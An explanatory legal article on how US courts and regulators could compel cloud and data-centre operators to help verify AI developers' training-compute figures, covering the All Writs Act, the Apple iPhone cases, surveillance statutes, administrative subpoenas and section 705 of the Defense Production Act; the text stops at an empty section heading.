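# How the law can compel cloud and data-centre operators to help verify AI developers' compute use

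## What is compute verification, and why does it need the help of cloud and data-centre operators?

Compute verification means checking what an AI developer says about how much computing power it used, where, and for what kind of work. Governments have begun to attach legal duties to large training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data, and they rely mostly on figures that developers report. Much of the evidence that could confirm or contradict those figures is held by other companies, which run the cloud services and data centres. No legislature appears to have written a statute to compel their help with verification, so a government that wants it has to use powers made for wiretapping, export control, business inspection and arms control.

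### Compute and its thresholds

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. An accelerator, a chip built for AI calculations and most commonly a data-centre GPU, can perform on the order of 10^15 FLOP per second. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish the total from the rate. A regulator can use the total, in FLOP, to see how much work a customer has done over a period, and the rate, in FLOP per second, to see how much capacity the customer has at a given moment. Thresholds for training runs use the total.

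The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. The developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). US measures have set the threshold ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

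*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the EU, US and British approaches and found that none had set up an independent technical means of checking developers' figures. The European Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate its compute either by tracking GPU usage or by working it out from the model's architecture (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*). The first method uses facts that a cloud company also knows, but the second needs details of the model that normally stay with the developer.

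A verifier must establish that the computing a developer declared was what the developer said it was, and that no large-scale computing went undeclared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The second is harder, because a training run that did not happen leaves no log to check. The standard answer is compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out a version in which a data-centre operator adds up all the verified uses of its chips and compares the total with the most that the chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a forbidden run, no such run took place there. The accounting has to cover the site's whole capacity, so it must include records about customers whom nobody suspects.

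### What operators can see

An operator is a company, separate from the developer, that runs the cloud service or data centre where the computing happens. A cloud provider owns the machines and rents out time on them. A colocation landlord rents out floor space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. Some developers own their data centres and have no operator.

Cloud providers know the most about AI developers' compute use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six of them. The table summarises its findings.

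| Kind of record | Examples | Does the cloud provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it, by giving false details |
| Billing | type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
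| Machine measurements | accelerator utilisation, memory traffic | Some providers do | Partly, in the same way |
| Content of the work | code, training data, settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

Heim and colleagues report that cloud providers look at customer data without permission only when they need to keep the cluster healthy or the law compels them. Confidential computing, a hardware protection that keeps data unreadable even to the provider while the chips process it, can prevent them from looking even then, so a court order could obtain much less from the provider.

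A colocation landlord sees far less. It can meter the power a tenant's racks draw, knows which network lines run into the room, and logs who enters. It does not bill by the accelerator-hour and normally has no software on the machines. Power readings are still useful because a working accelerator draws much more power than an idle one. But power use does not rise in proportion to the amount of computing. A climate simulation or a financial model can also produce power readings much like those of AI training, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

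When the developer owns the site, all the information listed in the table is held by the company under investigation. Outsiders such as the electricity supplier and the chip seller may have some idea of the site's size but know little about what runs there. According to Ansari, the main limitations of monitoring through billing records are that it misses this on-premises computing and gives no total across providers.

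### One training run, two operators

Suppose a developer trains a model for 100 days on 32,000 accelerators, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips do not work at their peak the whole time, so assume a utilisation of 40%. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula that a cloud provider would use to work out a customer's compute: peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators. A hundred days are 8.64 million seconds, which gives

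10^15 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 × 32,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The run exceeds the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If the developer splits the work evenly between two operators, each records about 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both sets of records are accurate, but neither operator can tell from its own records that the run exceeds the threshold.

Splitting the run in two does not bring it under the European threshold of 10^25, because each half is more than five times that figure. The developer would have to spread the run over twelve operators to keep each one below the threshold. How much a split can hide therefore depends on how high the legislature has set the threshold.

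How easily operators can detect a split training run also depends on how the developer divides the work. Heim and colleagues want operators to record the rate of computing as well as the total, to help catch customers who train a model partly with one provider and then continue with another. If the developer in the example uses all 32,000 accelerators at the first operator for 50 days and then moves to the second, each operator sees a customer computing at the speed of a reportable run and can flag it. If the developer instead uses 16,000 accelerators at each operator for the full 100 days, each sees half the speed as well as half the total, so the warning is weaker. This second arrangement is technically harder, because large training runs have needed their chips in one place. That constraint is loosening. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across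 continents over ordinary internet connections, although these are still small compared with frontier models.

A developer could stay under a reporting limit by splitting its compute use between two cloud providers, much as bank customers have long broken up large payments. To detect this, somebody has to notice that the two accounts belong to the same developer and then add the two figures together. Identity is the part of the record that a customer can falsify most easily. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform on which cloud providers share information, modelled on the one that US financial institutions use against fraud.

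### What the records can and cannot prove

Billing records show the most computation a customer could have done on the billed machines. In the example, the two operators together bill 76.8 million accelerator-hours, which at full speed would come to about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The actual amount depends on utilisation, and at anything under roughly 36% the run falls below 10^26. Avellar and Grunewald would let a provider that cannot measure utilisation use a default assumption instead. That is good enough for sorting customers into large and small, but for a run this close to the threshold, the choice of default determines whether it counts as above or below.

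Even a perfect count of operations can be disputed, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, a practice called recomputation. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. At that ratio, the developer in the example could honestly declare 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP when the hardware had done 1.1 × 10^26. The rule that sets the threshold must specify which number counts. *Training compute thresholds*, a study in a collection on the EU AI Act, also points to the need for standardised estimation methods.

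Distinguishing training from other work is even less certain. Software that sorts workloads by their technical traces has reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of AI model. However, Heim and colleagues caution that researchers mostly produced the test data themselves, in tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre. They add that a 5% error rate may be too high when false positives go to a regulator. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested this software against a customer who is trying to disguise the work. A match between the records and the developer's declaration is therefore decent evidence if the developer is honest, but much weaker if the developer is determined to cheat. The operator may also be dishonest, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their methods rely on documents that the company under review could falsify.

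Records also don't cover sites that no government knows of. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data from the research organisation Epoch AI, which had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. According to the paper, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 Nvidia H100-class accelerators, but may miss smaller ones. The site of either half of the split run would be large enough to detect, but the images would show a building and its cooling plant, not whose model was training inside.

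### Five levels of assistance

The idea that operators should do some of this checking took shape in 2024, when Heim and colleagues argued that compute providers could act as regulatory intermediaries, much as banks keep records and verify identities under anti-money-laundering rules. They proposed that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules. Executive Order 14110 had already told the US Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The department proposed rules to that effect before the order was revoked.

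For legal purposes, it is useful to sort the kinds of help operators could give into five levels, from least to most intrusive for their business.

1. Hand over existing records. An operator gives the regulator the invoices for one developer's 16,000 accelerators over 100 days.
2. Keep new records. The operator begins to log utilisation for every customer above a set number of accelerator-hours and reports each one's total in FLOP, twice a year in the scheme of Avellar and Grunewald.
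3. Monitor customers. The operator finds out who owns the company behind an account and watches whether its workloads look like training. A US export rule of November 2026 pushes foreign data centres towards the first half of this, with a threshold that can count capacity across "linked data centers", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.
4. Admit inspectors or equipment. The operator lets the verifier attach a device that stores a fingerprint and a time stamp of all traffic in and out of the data centre. The developer must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints, a method that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops.
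5. Redesign systems. The operator installs hardware that issues a receipt for each workload, so that the receipts can add up to the capacity of the whole data centre without giving away what the customers were doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this.

Almost everything the first two levels need already exists, but the fourth and fifth depend on unfinished engineering. In a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues judged that both chip-based checks and external devices will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The following year, Ansari similarly judged that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. If a court or legislature ordered help at the fourth or fifth level today, an operator would have to install something that nobody can yet supply in reliable form.

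### Targets, third parties and the orders that reach them

The target of an inquiry is the person or company whose conduct is in question, which in the example is the developer. The two operators are third parties. Nobody accuses them of anything, but they hold the evidence. Answering an order takes staff time and may drive away customers, and courts tend to look more closely at a burden when it falls on a third party.

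Four legal instruments can put such a burden on them. A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony. Courts issue subpoenas, and so do many agencies, which then go to court if the recipient refuses. A subpoena ordinarily reaches documents that already exist, so it suits little beyond the first level of assistance. A warrant is a judge's permission for officials to search a place or seize things, usually after they have shown good reason to expect evidence there. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and disobeying it can be punished as contempt. It can cover future conduct, as an order for new logging or monitoring would need to. All three normally arise from a particular case or investigation and apply to a particular recipient. A regulation is a general rule that an agency makes under powers the legislature has given it. It binds every company that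 fits its description, whether or not the agency knows the company exists.

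## Can a US court order an operator to help under existing law?

A US federal court can order an operator to help with a criminal investigation or lawsuit that is already under way. It can readily demand records the operator already has, and it can sometimes demand continuing help, such as extra logging or a wiretap. Courts' authority to make a company build something new is much less certain, and existing law gives them hardly any way to order checks on customers whom nobody suspects. The relevant law, all of which predates large AI training runs, consists of a statute from 1789, three surveillance laws and the ordinary rules of civil procedure.

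### The All Writs Act and the telephone company

The All Writs Act lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to aid their jurisdiction and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The First Congress passed the original version in 1789 so that courts could do their work without waiting for Congress to create every procedure they might need. A court can use the Act only to support a case, warrant or order that it already has on some other legal basis.

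The main precedent for using the Act against uninvolved companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977). In March 1976 the FBI suspected that a gambling ring was using two telephones at an address in New York City. A district court found probable cause and allowed agents to install pen registers, which record the numbers dialled from a telephone but not the conversation. It also ordered the telephone company to provide whatever facilities and technical help the agents needed, and the FBI to pay for them at prevailing rates. The order was to expire after 20 days, or sooner if the agents identified the ring.

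The company told the FBI agents which wires served the two telephones but refused to lease them spare lines, which would have let them put the pen registers out of sight outside the building. It suggested that they run their own cables from the apartment. The agents searched the neighbourhood for four days but found nowhere to do this without alerting the suspects. The company supplied the lines only after the courts refused to suspend the order. An appeals court then ruled that the district court should not have ordered the company to help without specific authority from Congress. The appeals judges feared setting a precedent for forcing unwilling third parties to help the government.

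The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with four of the nine justices dissenting on the question of compelled help. Justice White wrote for the majority that the Act can reach people who have done nothing wrong if they are in a position to frustrate a court order. He reasoned that the suspects were using the company's own lines, and that the company was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public. It already used pen registers to check bills and detect fraud. Helping took little effort, the government was paying for it, and the FBI had no other way to carry out the surveillance. Later courts have condensed this reasoning into three factors: how close the third party is to the matter, how heavy the burden on it is, and whether the government needs its help. White added that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens, but he did not say when a burden becomes unreasonable.

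As of March 2016, this was the Supreme Court's most recent case applying the Act to a telecommunications provider (South Carolina Public Radio, 2016). Lower courts therefore had to apply a decision about telephone lines to smartphones, and would have to apply it to data centres too.

A cloud provider has much in common with the telephone company. It owns the machines the customer uses and already measures their use for billing. It is not a public utility, though, and can choose its customers. A colocation landlord is further from the customer's activity because it owns only the building and the power supply. But its power meters are very similar to pen registers, because the landlord already uses them for billing and they record the amount of activity but not its content.

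### The two Apple cases

In February 2016 two magistrate judges, who handle warrants and other preliminary matters in the federal courts, reached opposite results under the All Writs Act. In both cases the government had a warrant to search a locked iPhone and wanted Apple to help it get past the passcode.

The California phone belonged to a county health department, which had issued it to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in December 2015. The department agreed to the search. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc* (2016), the phone's software could make the data permanently unreadable after ten wrong guesses at the passcode, and it imposed delays between guesses that rose to an hour after the ninth. Only Apple could change these settings, because the phone would run only software that Apple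 had cryptographically signed. The prosecutors listed earlier All Writs orders that had required a telephone company to trace calls, a credit-card company to produce customer records and a landlord to hand over security-camera tapes.

Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California granted the application on the day it was filed. Her *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable the erasure function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically and remove the delays the software added. Apple could do this by writing software that would run only on that phone, or by another method if the government agreed. Apple had to tell the government the reasonable cost of the work and had five business days to object that it was unreasonably burdensome.

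Apple objected, arguing among other things that forcing it to write code would violate its right to free speech. On 21 March the government told the court that an outside party might be able to unlock the phone, and a week later it reported that it had accessed the data without Apple's help (Choi, 2017). The next day Pym cancelled her order without ruling on Apple's objections and denied both sides' motions as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide (Pym, 2016, *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*).

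The New York phone belonged to Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine case who later pleaded guilty. It ran an older operating system, and Apple said it could unlock the phone and would do so if a court lawfully ordered it to. Apple had done this at least 70 times before, and it supplied technical wording for the order. Judge Orenstein declined to sign without hearing Apple's side, and after written arguments and a hearing, he refused the government's request (*In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, 2016).

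Orenstein's main reason was that an order is not "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" if it would confer a power that Congress has considered and decided not to grant. The government argued that the Act allows courts to order anything that Congress has not prohibited. On that reading, Orenstein objected, a court could grant a power the day after every member of both houses had voted against a bill to create it, since no statute would forbid it.

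Orenstein also relied on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telecommunications carriers to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. Congress exempted "information services" from that duty, and he thought Apple could claim the exemption. He considered it a close call whether CALEA and related statutes implicitly banned the order.

He then found that closeness, burden and necessity all favoured Apple. Feng owned the phone, and Apple had no part in his crimes. The burden included the damage to Apple's reputation for protecting customers and the prospect of many similar orders, since about a dozen other requests were pending. The government also had not proved that it needed Apple's help. In an unrelated case a few months earlier, it had told a court that Homeland Security technicians had technology to override an iPhone's passcode.

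Orenstein refused an order that demanded much less engineering than the one Pym signed, so the amount of work does not explain why the judges differed. Pym acted on the prosecutors' draft before Apple had responded, and her order contains no legal reasoning. Orenstein considered arguments from both sides and rejected the government's reading of the Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*, the government appealed his decision but withdrew the appeal in April 2016 after someone gave investigators the passcode. Neither case produced an appellate ruling on whether a court can make a company write software.

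An operator resisting an order could use much of Orenstein's reasoning. CALEA defines information services to include "storing, transforming, processing" information via telecommunications, which describes a cloud service well. However, a cloud provider would have a weaker argument than Apple that it is too far removed from the case, because its customer is using the provider's property. Orenstein's reasoning also creates a risk for anyone who proposes new legislation. If Congress debated a compute-verification bill and rejected it, a court that followed him would be less willing to order the same help than if Congress had never discussed it.

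### Assistance clauses in the surveillance laws

Congress has passed laws requiring third parties to help with some kinds of surveillance. In 1970 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that courts could not make a telephone company help with a wiretap. Congress responded the same year by adding an assistance clause to Title III, the federal wiretap law of 1968. The current clause covers communication providers, landlords, custodians and any "other person" whose help is necessary. They must provide information, facilities and technical assistance.

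Congress later passed separate laws on pen registers and on records that providers store. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual explains that Title III covers the content of communications, while the pen-register law covers addressing and other non-content information. The table compares all three laws.

| | Wiretaps (18 U.S.C. 2518) | Pen registers (18 U.S.C. 3121–3127) | Stored records (18 U.S.C. 2703) |
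|---|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | Content, in real time | Dialling, routing, addressing and signalling information, in real time | Records and content that the provider already holds |
| What it must show | Probable cause, and that ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work | A certificate that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation | A subpoena for basic customer details, a court order for other records, normally a warrant for content |
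| How long it lasts | Up to 30 days, renewable | Up to 60 days, renewable | One handover; the provider must also preserve existing records on request for 90 days, renewable once |
| Who pays | The government, for reasonable expenses | The government, for reasonable expenses | The government, for the necessary costs of finding and copying records, with some exceptions |
| Secrecy | The provider may not reveal the wiretap unless legal process requires it | The provider may not reveal the order until the court allows it | The provider may tell the customer unless a court issues a separate secrecy order |

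Congress replaced payment "at the prevailing rates" under Title III with payment for reasonable expenses, according to amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. An operator could therefore recover the cost of its engineers' time. It is less clear whether it could charge its full commercial price for accelerators it had to take out of use.

All three laws protect a company from lawsuits over help it gives in accordance with an order. A company that relied in good faith on an order that later turns out to be defective also has a defence. This protection does not cover the loss of customers who no longer trust the operator. A company that refuses to comply risks being held in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines that grow until it obeys. An operator that thinks an order is unlawful usually asks the court to cancel or narrow it.

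These laws fit some operators better than others. The stored-records law covers computing companies only if they offer "computer storage or processing services" to the public. A cloud provider that rents accelerators to anyone who can pay plainly does so. A company that runs one data centre for one developer could argue that it does not serve the public. A colocation landlord supplies neither storage nor processing, so investigators would normally use an ordinary subpoena or search warrant to get its power readings and entry logs. Title III, however, expressly names landlords.

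### Help that shuts down the customer's service

The Ninth Circuit examined the limits of the Title III clause in *The Company v. United States*. The company, which the court did not name, ran a service that connected drivers with emergency help, directions and roadside assistance. If a car was stolen, the company could open a cellular connection to it and listen to the people inside. The FBI obtained a series of 30-day orders for the company's help in using this feature to eavesdrop on suspects. The company complied with the first order but not the next, and the government asked the district court to hold the company in contempt. The judge declined but ordered the company to comply, which it did while it appealed.

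Berzon (2003), writing for a 2-1 majority in *In the Matter of the Application of the United States*, held that the company was a communication provider even though it bought its airtime from a cellular network. She also held that it was an "other person" under the clause, a term she read to mean someone who provides a service to the target and is uniquely placed to help with the interception. She rejected the company's argument that the clause reached only those who owned the facilities used for a crime. Cloud providers and colocation landlords would both find it hard to argue that they fall outside so broad a definition.

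The company won anyway, because the clause requires "a minimum of interference" with the target's service. While the FBI was listening, the driver could not get directions or roadside help. The emergency button only sent a tone down the open line, where an FBI agent might be the only person to hear it. The company could therefore no longer guarantee the emergency response it had promised its customers (Stanford CIS, 2003). Berzon held that the clause permits some interference but not a complete shutdown of a service. She compared it to telling a carpenter to do a routine repair with a minimum of expense, which would not authorise a million-dollar job even if nobody could do the repair for less.

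In his dissent in *United States for an Order Authorizing the Roving Interception of Oral Communications*, Judge Richard Tallman argued that the majority had not identified any real disruption, and that a company facing serious harm could rely on the general rule against undue burdens instead. That rule would give courts more room to weigh the investigation against the disruption, and would leave the company less certain of the outcome.

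Under the majority's rule, a court could accept a monitoring device in a data centre that slowed the developer's traffic slightly, treating this as a minimum of interference. If installing the device meant stopping the developer's accelerators for as long as the monitoring lasted, the operator could resist the order by relying directly on the majority's decision. The wording of the clause protects only the service to the person under surveillance, so the operator would have to argue that disruption to its other customers was an undue burden.

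### Civil subpoenas and decrees

Evidence can also come out in a civil lawsuit, for instance if investors sue a developer for misleading them about its training runs. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer for either side can serve a subpoena on a company outside the case, such as a cloud or data-centre operator. The subpoena can require testimony, documents, electronic data or an inspection of premises. If the operator objects and a judge orders it to comply, the order must protect it from significant expense. Judges must also cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, and they may do so to protect trade secrets. A court can hold an operator in contempt if it disobeys a subpoena without an adequate excuse.

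Rule 45 is for collecting evidence in a particular lawsuit, so it does not make the operator start a new logging programme. A civil litigant also cannot use it to get the content of a customer's stored communications from a provider, because the stored-records law makes no exception for civil subpoenas. The same law lets providers give non-content records to private parties but restricts what they may give the government. A private litigant can therefore get utilisation logs with a subpoena, while prosecutors need a court order or warrant to get the same logs from a cloud provider.

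If the developer loses the lawsuit or settles it, the court can issue a decree that governs its conduct for years. The decree could require the developer to record all its computing and let an independent monitor check the figures. Under Rule 65(d)(2), however, an injunction binds only the parties and, if they have actual notice of it, the parties' officers, agents, employees and lawyers and anyone who acts in concert with them. An operator that sells ordinary computing time is not bound just because its customer is bound. But it could be in contempt if it knew that the decree prohibited a training run and helped the developer carry it out secretly.

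A decree can avoid part of this problem by requiring the developer to buy computing only from operators that agree to keep utilisation records and send them to the monitor. The operator's duty then comes from its contract, and the developer's consent allows the operator to share the records. The U.S. Supreme Court has also said that the All Writs Act can reach people who could frustrate an existing court order, such as a decree. A judge might therefore be able to order a reluctant operator to give modest help with the decree, although this goes beyond the facts of *New York Telephone*.

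### Testing the powers on the split training run

Suppose the developer from the earlier example is using 16,000 accelerators at each of two cloud providers for 100 days. It tells a federal agency that the planned run will use 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves out the compute at the second provider. Knowingly giving a federal agency false information about a material matter is a crime, even if no rule required the developer to report the run. Prosecutors open an investigation on day 40.

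Prosecutors could get existing records more easily than other kinds of help. They could subpoena each provider for the customer's name, payment details and the type and length of service. To get detailed usage records as well, they would need a court order, supported by specific facts showing that the records were relevant and material to the investigation. By the end of the run, each provider would have recorded 38.4 million accelerator-hours. Together, the records would be strong evidence that the developer had left out half its computing. But prosecutors would have to know about both providers, because an order naming one would not ordinarily apply to the other.

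Records that do not yet exist are harder to get. The duty to preserve evidence covers what the provider already has on day 40 and does not require it to create logs for the remaining 60 days. A pen-register order could cover those 60 days, but it would show where traffic was going, not how hard the accelerators were working. Prosecutors would probably combine a search warrant with an All Writs order to obtain utilisation readings. If the provider already takes these readings and deletes them after a week, an order to keep them would closely resemble the one in *New York Telephone*, because the tool exists, the effort is small and the government can pay. If the provider has never measured utilisation, it would have to install and maintain new software, and Apple's arguments about burden become more relevant.

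The prosecutors could also ask for help monitoring the developer. A Title III order would let them intercept its communications if they showed probable cause and explained why ordinary methods would not work. Orders to intercept electronic communications are available for any federal felony. The prosecutors could also require the provider to disclose what it knows about who owns the company behind the account. Existing powers provide little basis for making the provider investigate the ownership of all its customers or monitor everyone's workloads for signs of training, since the investigation concerns one developer.

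A search warrant could allow agents to enter the data centre and collect evidence of the false statement. A device that takes fingerprints of network traffic has to read the traffic first, so prosecutors would be safer with a wiretap order than a pen-register order. They would need two consecutive 30-day orders to cover the rest of the run, or four if they had begun monitoring on the first day of the run. The provider would have to help connect the device, subject to the rule against shutting down the service. But the device described earlier would also record the traffic of customers who have nothing to do with the case. A court would probably require the agents to restrict it to the developer's connections, so it could not show that nobody else at the site was carrying out a large undeclared run.

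An order to redesign the system is the least likely to succeed. The provider might have to interrupt the training run and replace or modify thousands of machines to install hardware that issues a receipt for each workload. The closest precedent, the California order against Apple, concerned temporary software for one phone and never survived a challenge. CALEA also does not authorise law enforcement agencies "to require any specific design of equipment" from communication providers. Justia's *1994 US Code* (1994) shows that the wiretap statute links to CALEA's enforcement provisions, but those provisions concern telecommunications carriers. In *The Company*, the district court had classified the car service as a carrier, and the government did not defend that ruling on appeal. An operator renting out accelerators would be an even less plausible carrier than the car service.

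### Routine checks have no case to support them

Without the false statement, most of these powers would be unavailable. Using more than 10^26 FLOP is not itself a crime, so prosecutors could not show probable cause for a wiretap, certify that a pen register would serve a criminal investigation, or justify a court order for detailed usage records. Civil subpoenas require a lawsuit, and an All Writs order requires a warrant, decree or other proceeding to assist. Routine verification could not rely on most of these powers, because it is meant to work before anyone has grounds for suspicion and has to cover every customer at a site.

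The closest precedent is a workplace safety case. In 1978, inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted employees at a Montana lumber company to wear small devices that measured noise and air quality. The company forbade it, saying the devices could distract workers or catch in machinery. The inspectors had a valid administrative warrant, which does not require suspicion of a crime, but only three employees wore the devices, and the results were inconclusive. OSHA asked the courts to order the company to change its policy, relying on the All Writs Act and *New York Telephone*.

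In *Plum Creek Lumber Company v. Hutton* (Kilkenny, 1979), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the devices were a reasonable way to inspect but refused to order the company to allow them, because it found no law that required this. The company did not use such devices itself, and it would bear the cost of any accident. OSHA also had other methods, such as placing a stationary sampler near a machine or having one of its own staff follow a worker. OSHA said that an inspection without the devices would take five times as long, but the court held that the Act does not authorise courts to impose extra risks on a company merely to make an investigation more efficient.

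A data-centre operator could make much the same argument against a monitoring device. It would point to the risk of outages or leaked customer data and ask why the government could not use invoices and power readings instead. If the verifier could not get the information it needed from those sources, the operator's position would be weaker than the lumber company's. It would also be weaker because the operator would be a third party, whereas the lumber company was itself the target of the inspection. Kilkenny accepted that courts can order a third party to give "nonburdensome technical assistance" in support of a valid warrant, and the prosecutors in the California Apple case quoted that passage. A regulator with an administrative warrant to check a developer's computing might therefore be able to get an All Writs order for simple help from the operator, without suspecting anyone of a crime.

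That would remove the need for a criminal case, but the regulator would still need legal authority to inspect. OSHA had a statute that let it enter workplaces, but nothing specified the wearable devices, so in 1982 it amended its inspection regulation to cover attaching personal sampling equipment. Two years later, in *Donovan v. Enterprise Foundry Inc*, a different appeals court reversed a ruling that had struck down an inspection warrant partly because of such devices. Congress appears to have passed no compute inspection statute that could support a warrant, and no rule about what equipment inspectors may attach.

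## What can US regulators demand from operators without going to court first?

US regulators can demand records from a company, and often written answers to questions, without a judge's permission and without suspecting anyone of an offence. These demands suit routine verification better than court orders, which need a criminal case or lawsuit. An operator that refuses will usually get a hearing before it faces a penalty, but judges defer heavily to regulators. The harder problem for regulators is finding a statute that authorises them to ask about the size of a training run. The best candidate is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews the Act again.

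### Administrative subpoenas

Congress has given many agencies the power to issue administrative subpoenas, which an agency official signs instead of a judge. The agency sends the operator a list of the documents it wants and a deadline, and the operator's lawyers usually try to negotiate a shorter list. An operator that refuses risks contempt only if the agency gets a federal district court to order compliance and the operator still refuses.

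The Supreme Court laid down the test for enforcement in two cases. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), it held that the official who enforced the federal minimum wage could demand newspaper publishers' records without first showing that the wage law covered them. He did not need probable cause either, because a demand for documents is not a physical search. It was enough that Congress had authorised the investigation, that the documents were relevant to it and that the demand was not excessively broad.

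In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection. The order required salt producers to report how they were complying with a court decree on their pricing. They had to write new reports, not just hand over papers already in their files. Justice Jackson compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate a possible breach of the law "just because it wants assurance" that there is none. A court should enforce an agency's demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

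Suppose an agency subpoenas the first of the two cloud providers in the split training run, asking how many accelerators of each type the developer rented on each of the 100 days. The agency can easily show relevance, because the provider's 38.4 million accelerator-hours bear directly on whether the developer's declared figure is true. The scope is also reasonable, because the request covers one customer and the answer is in the billing system.

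The agency could make a broader demand, requiring every large cloud provider to list the customers that used more than about 6.9 million accelerator-hours in the past year. That is the time needed for 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation on the chips in the example. The developer would appear on both providers' lists, so the agency could find the two halves of the run without knowing in advance where to look. The demand would still have a clear limit, and under *Morton Salt* the agency would not need to suspect any of the customers.

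The difficult part of the test is showing that the agency has authority to investigate. The Securities and Exchange Commission could ask about compute if a listed developer might have misled investors about it, and the FTC could ask if the developer might have deceived consumers. An agency that only wanted to know whether the run had passed 10^26 FLOP would have to identify a statute that authorises it to find out.

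If the operator is a public cloud provider, the stored-records law still limits a subpoena to basic customer details, such as the length and type of service. Accelerator-hours arguably fit that description, but utilisation logs probably do not. Prosecutors would use a court order to get the logs, but a regulator could not get that order without a criminal investigation. A regulator with authority over the developer could instead ask the developer to consent to the logs' release.

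### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the president could direct industry towards the needs of the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for purposes ranging from missiles to baby formula (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its best-known provisions let the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and subsidise production, while section 705 lets the president find out what industry can do.

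The Defense Production Act, as now worded in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from "any person" "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require people to keep records and submit reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, records, "premises or property". The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act or its regulations. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether the country's industrial base can support national defence. Presidents have delegated much of this work to the Commerce Department.

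Section 705 covers the first two levels of assistance almost word for word, so regulators can require an operator to report what it has and to keep records it would not otherwise keep. The section could also support a demand for a customer's identity, though the text does not mention monitoring customers. Its reference to premises and property gives inspectors an argument for entering a data centre, subject to the constitutional rules on physical inspection. The section does not mention attaching equipment or redesigning systems.

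The president must also issue regulations that set two conditions for using the power. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. An operator could use the second condition to resist questions it has already answered for another regulator.

Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the revenue at stake. At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, either provider in the example would earn about $77 million from the developer's half of the run. The possibility of prison for an executive is a stronger deterrent. The government can also ask a district court to order the operator to comply, and the court can hold it in contempt if it disobeys.

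The section also gives operators some protection. They can send certified copies instead of original records, and anyone who has to testify can bring a lawyer. If an operator asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks that rule faces the same penalties as an operator that refuses to answer. The rule does not clearly override the stored-records law, so a cloud provider could still object to a demand for detailed logs about a named customer.

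### Temporary renewals

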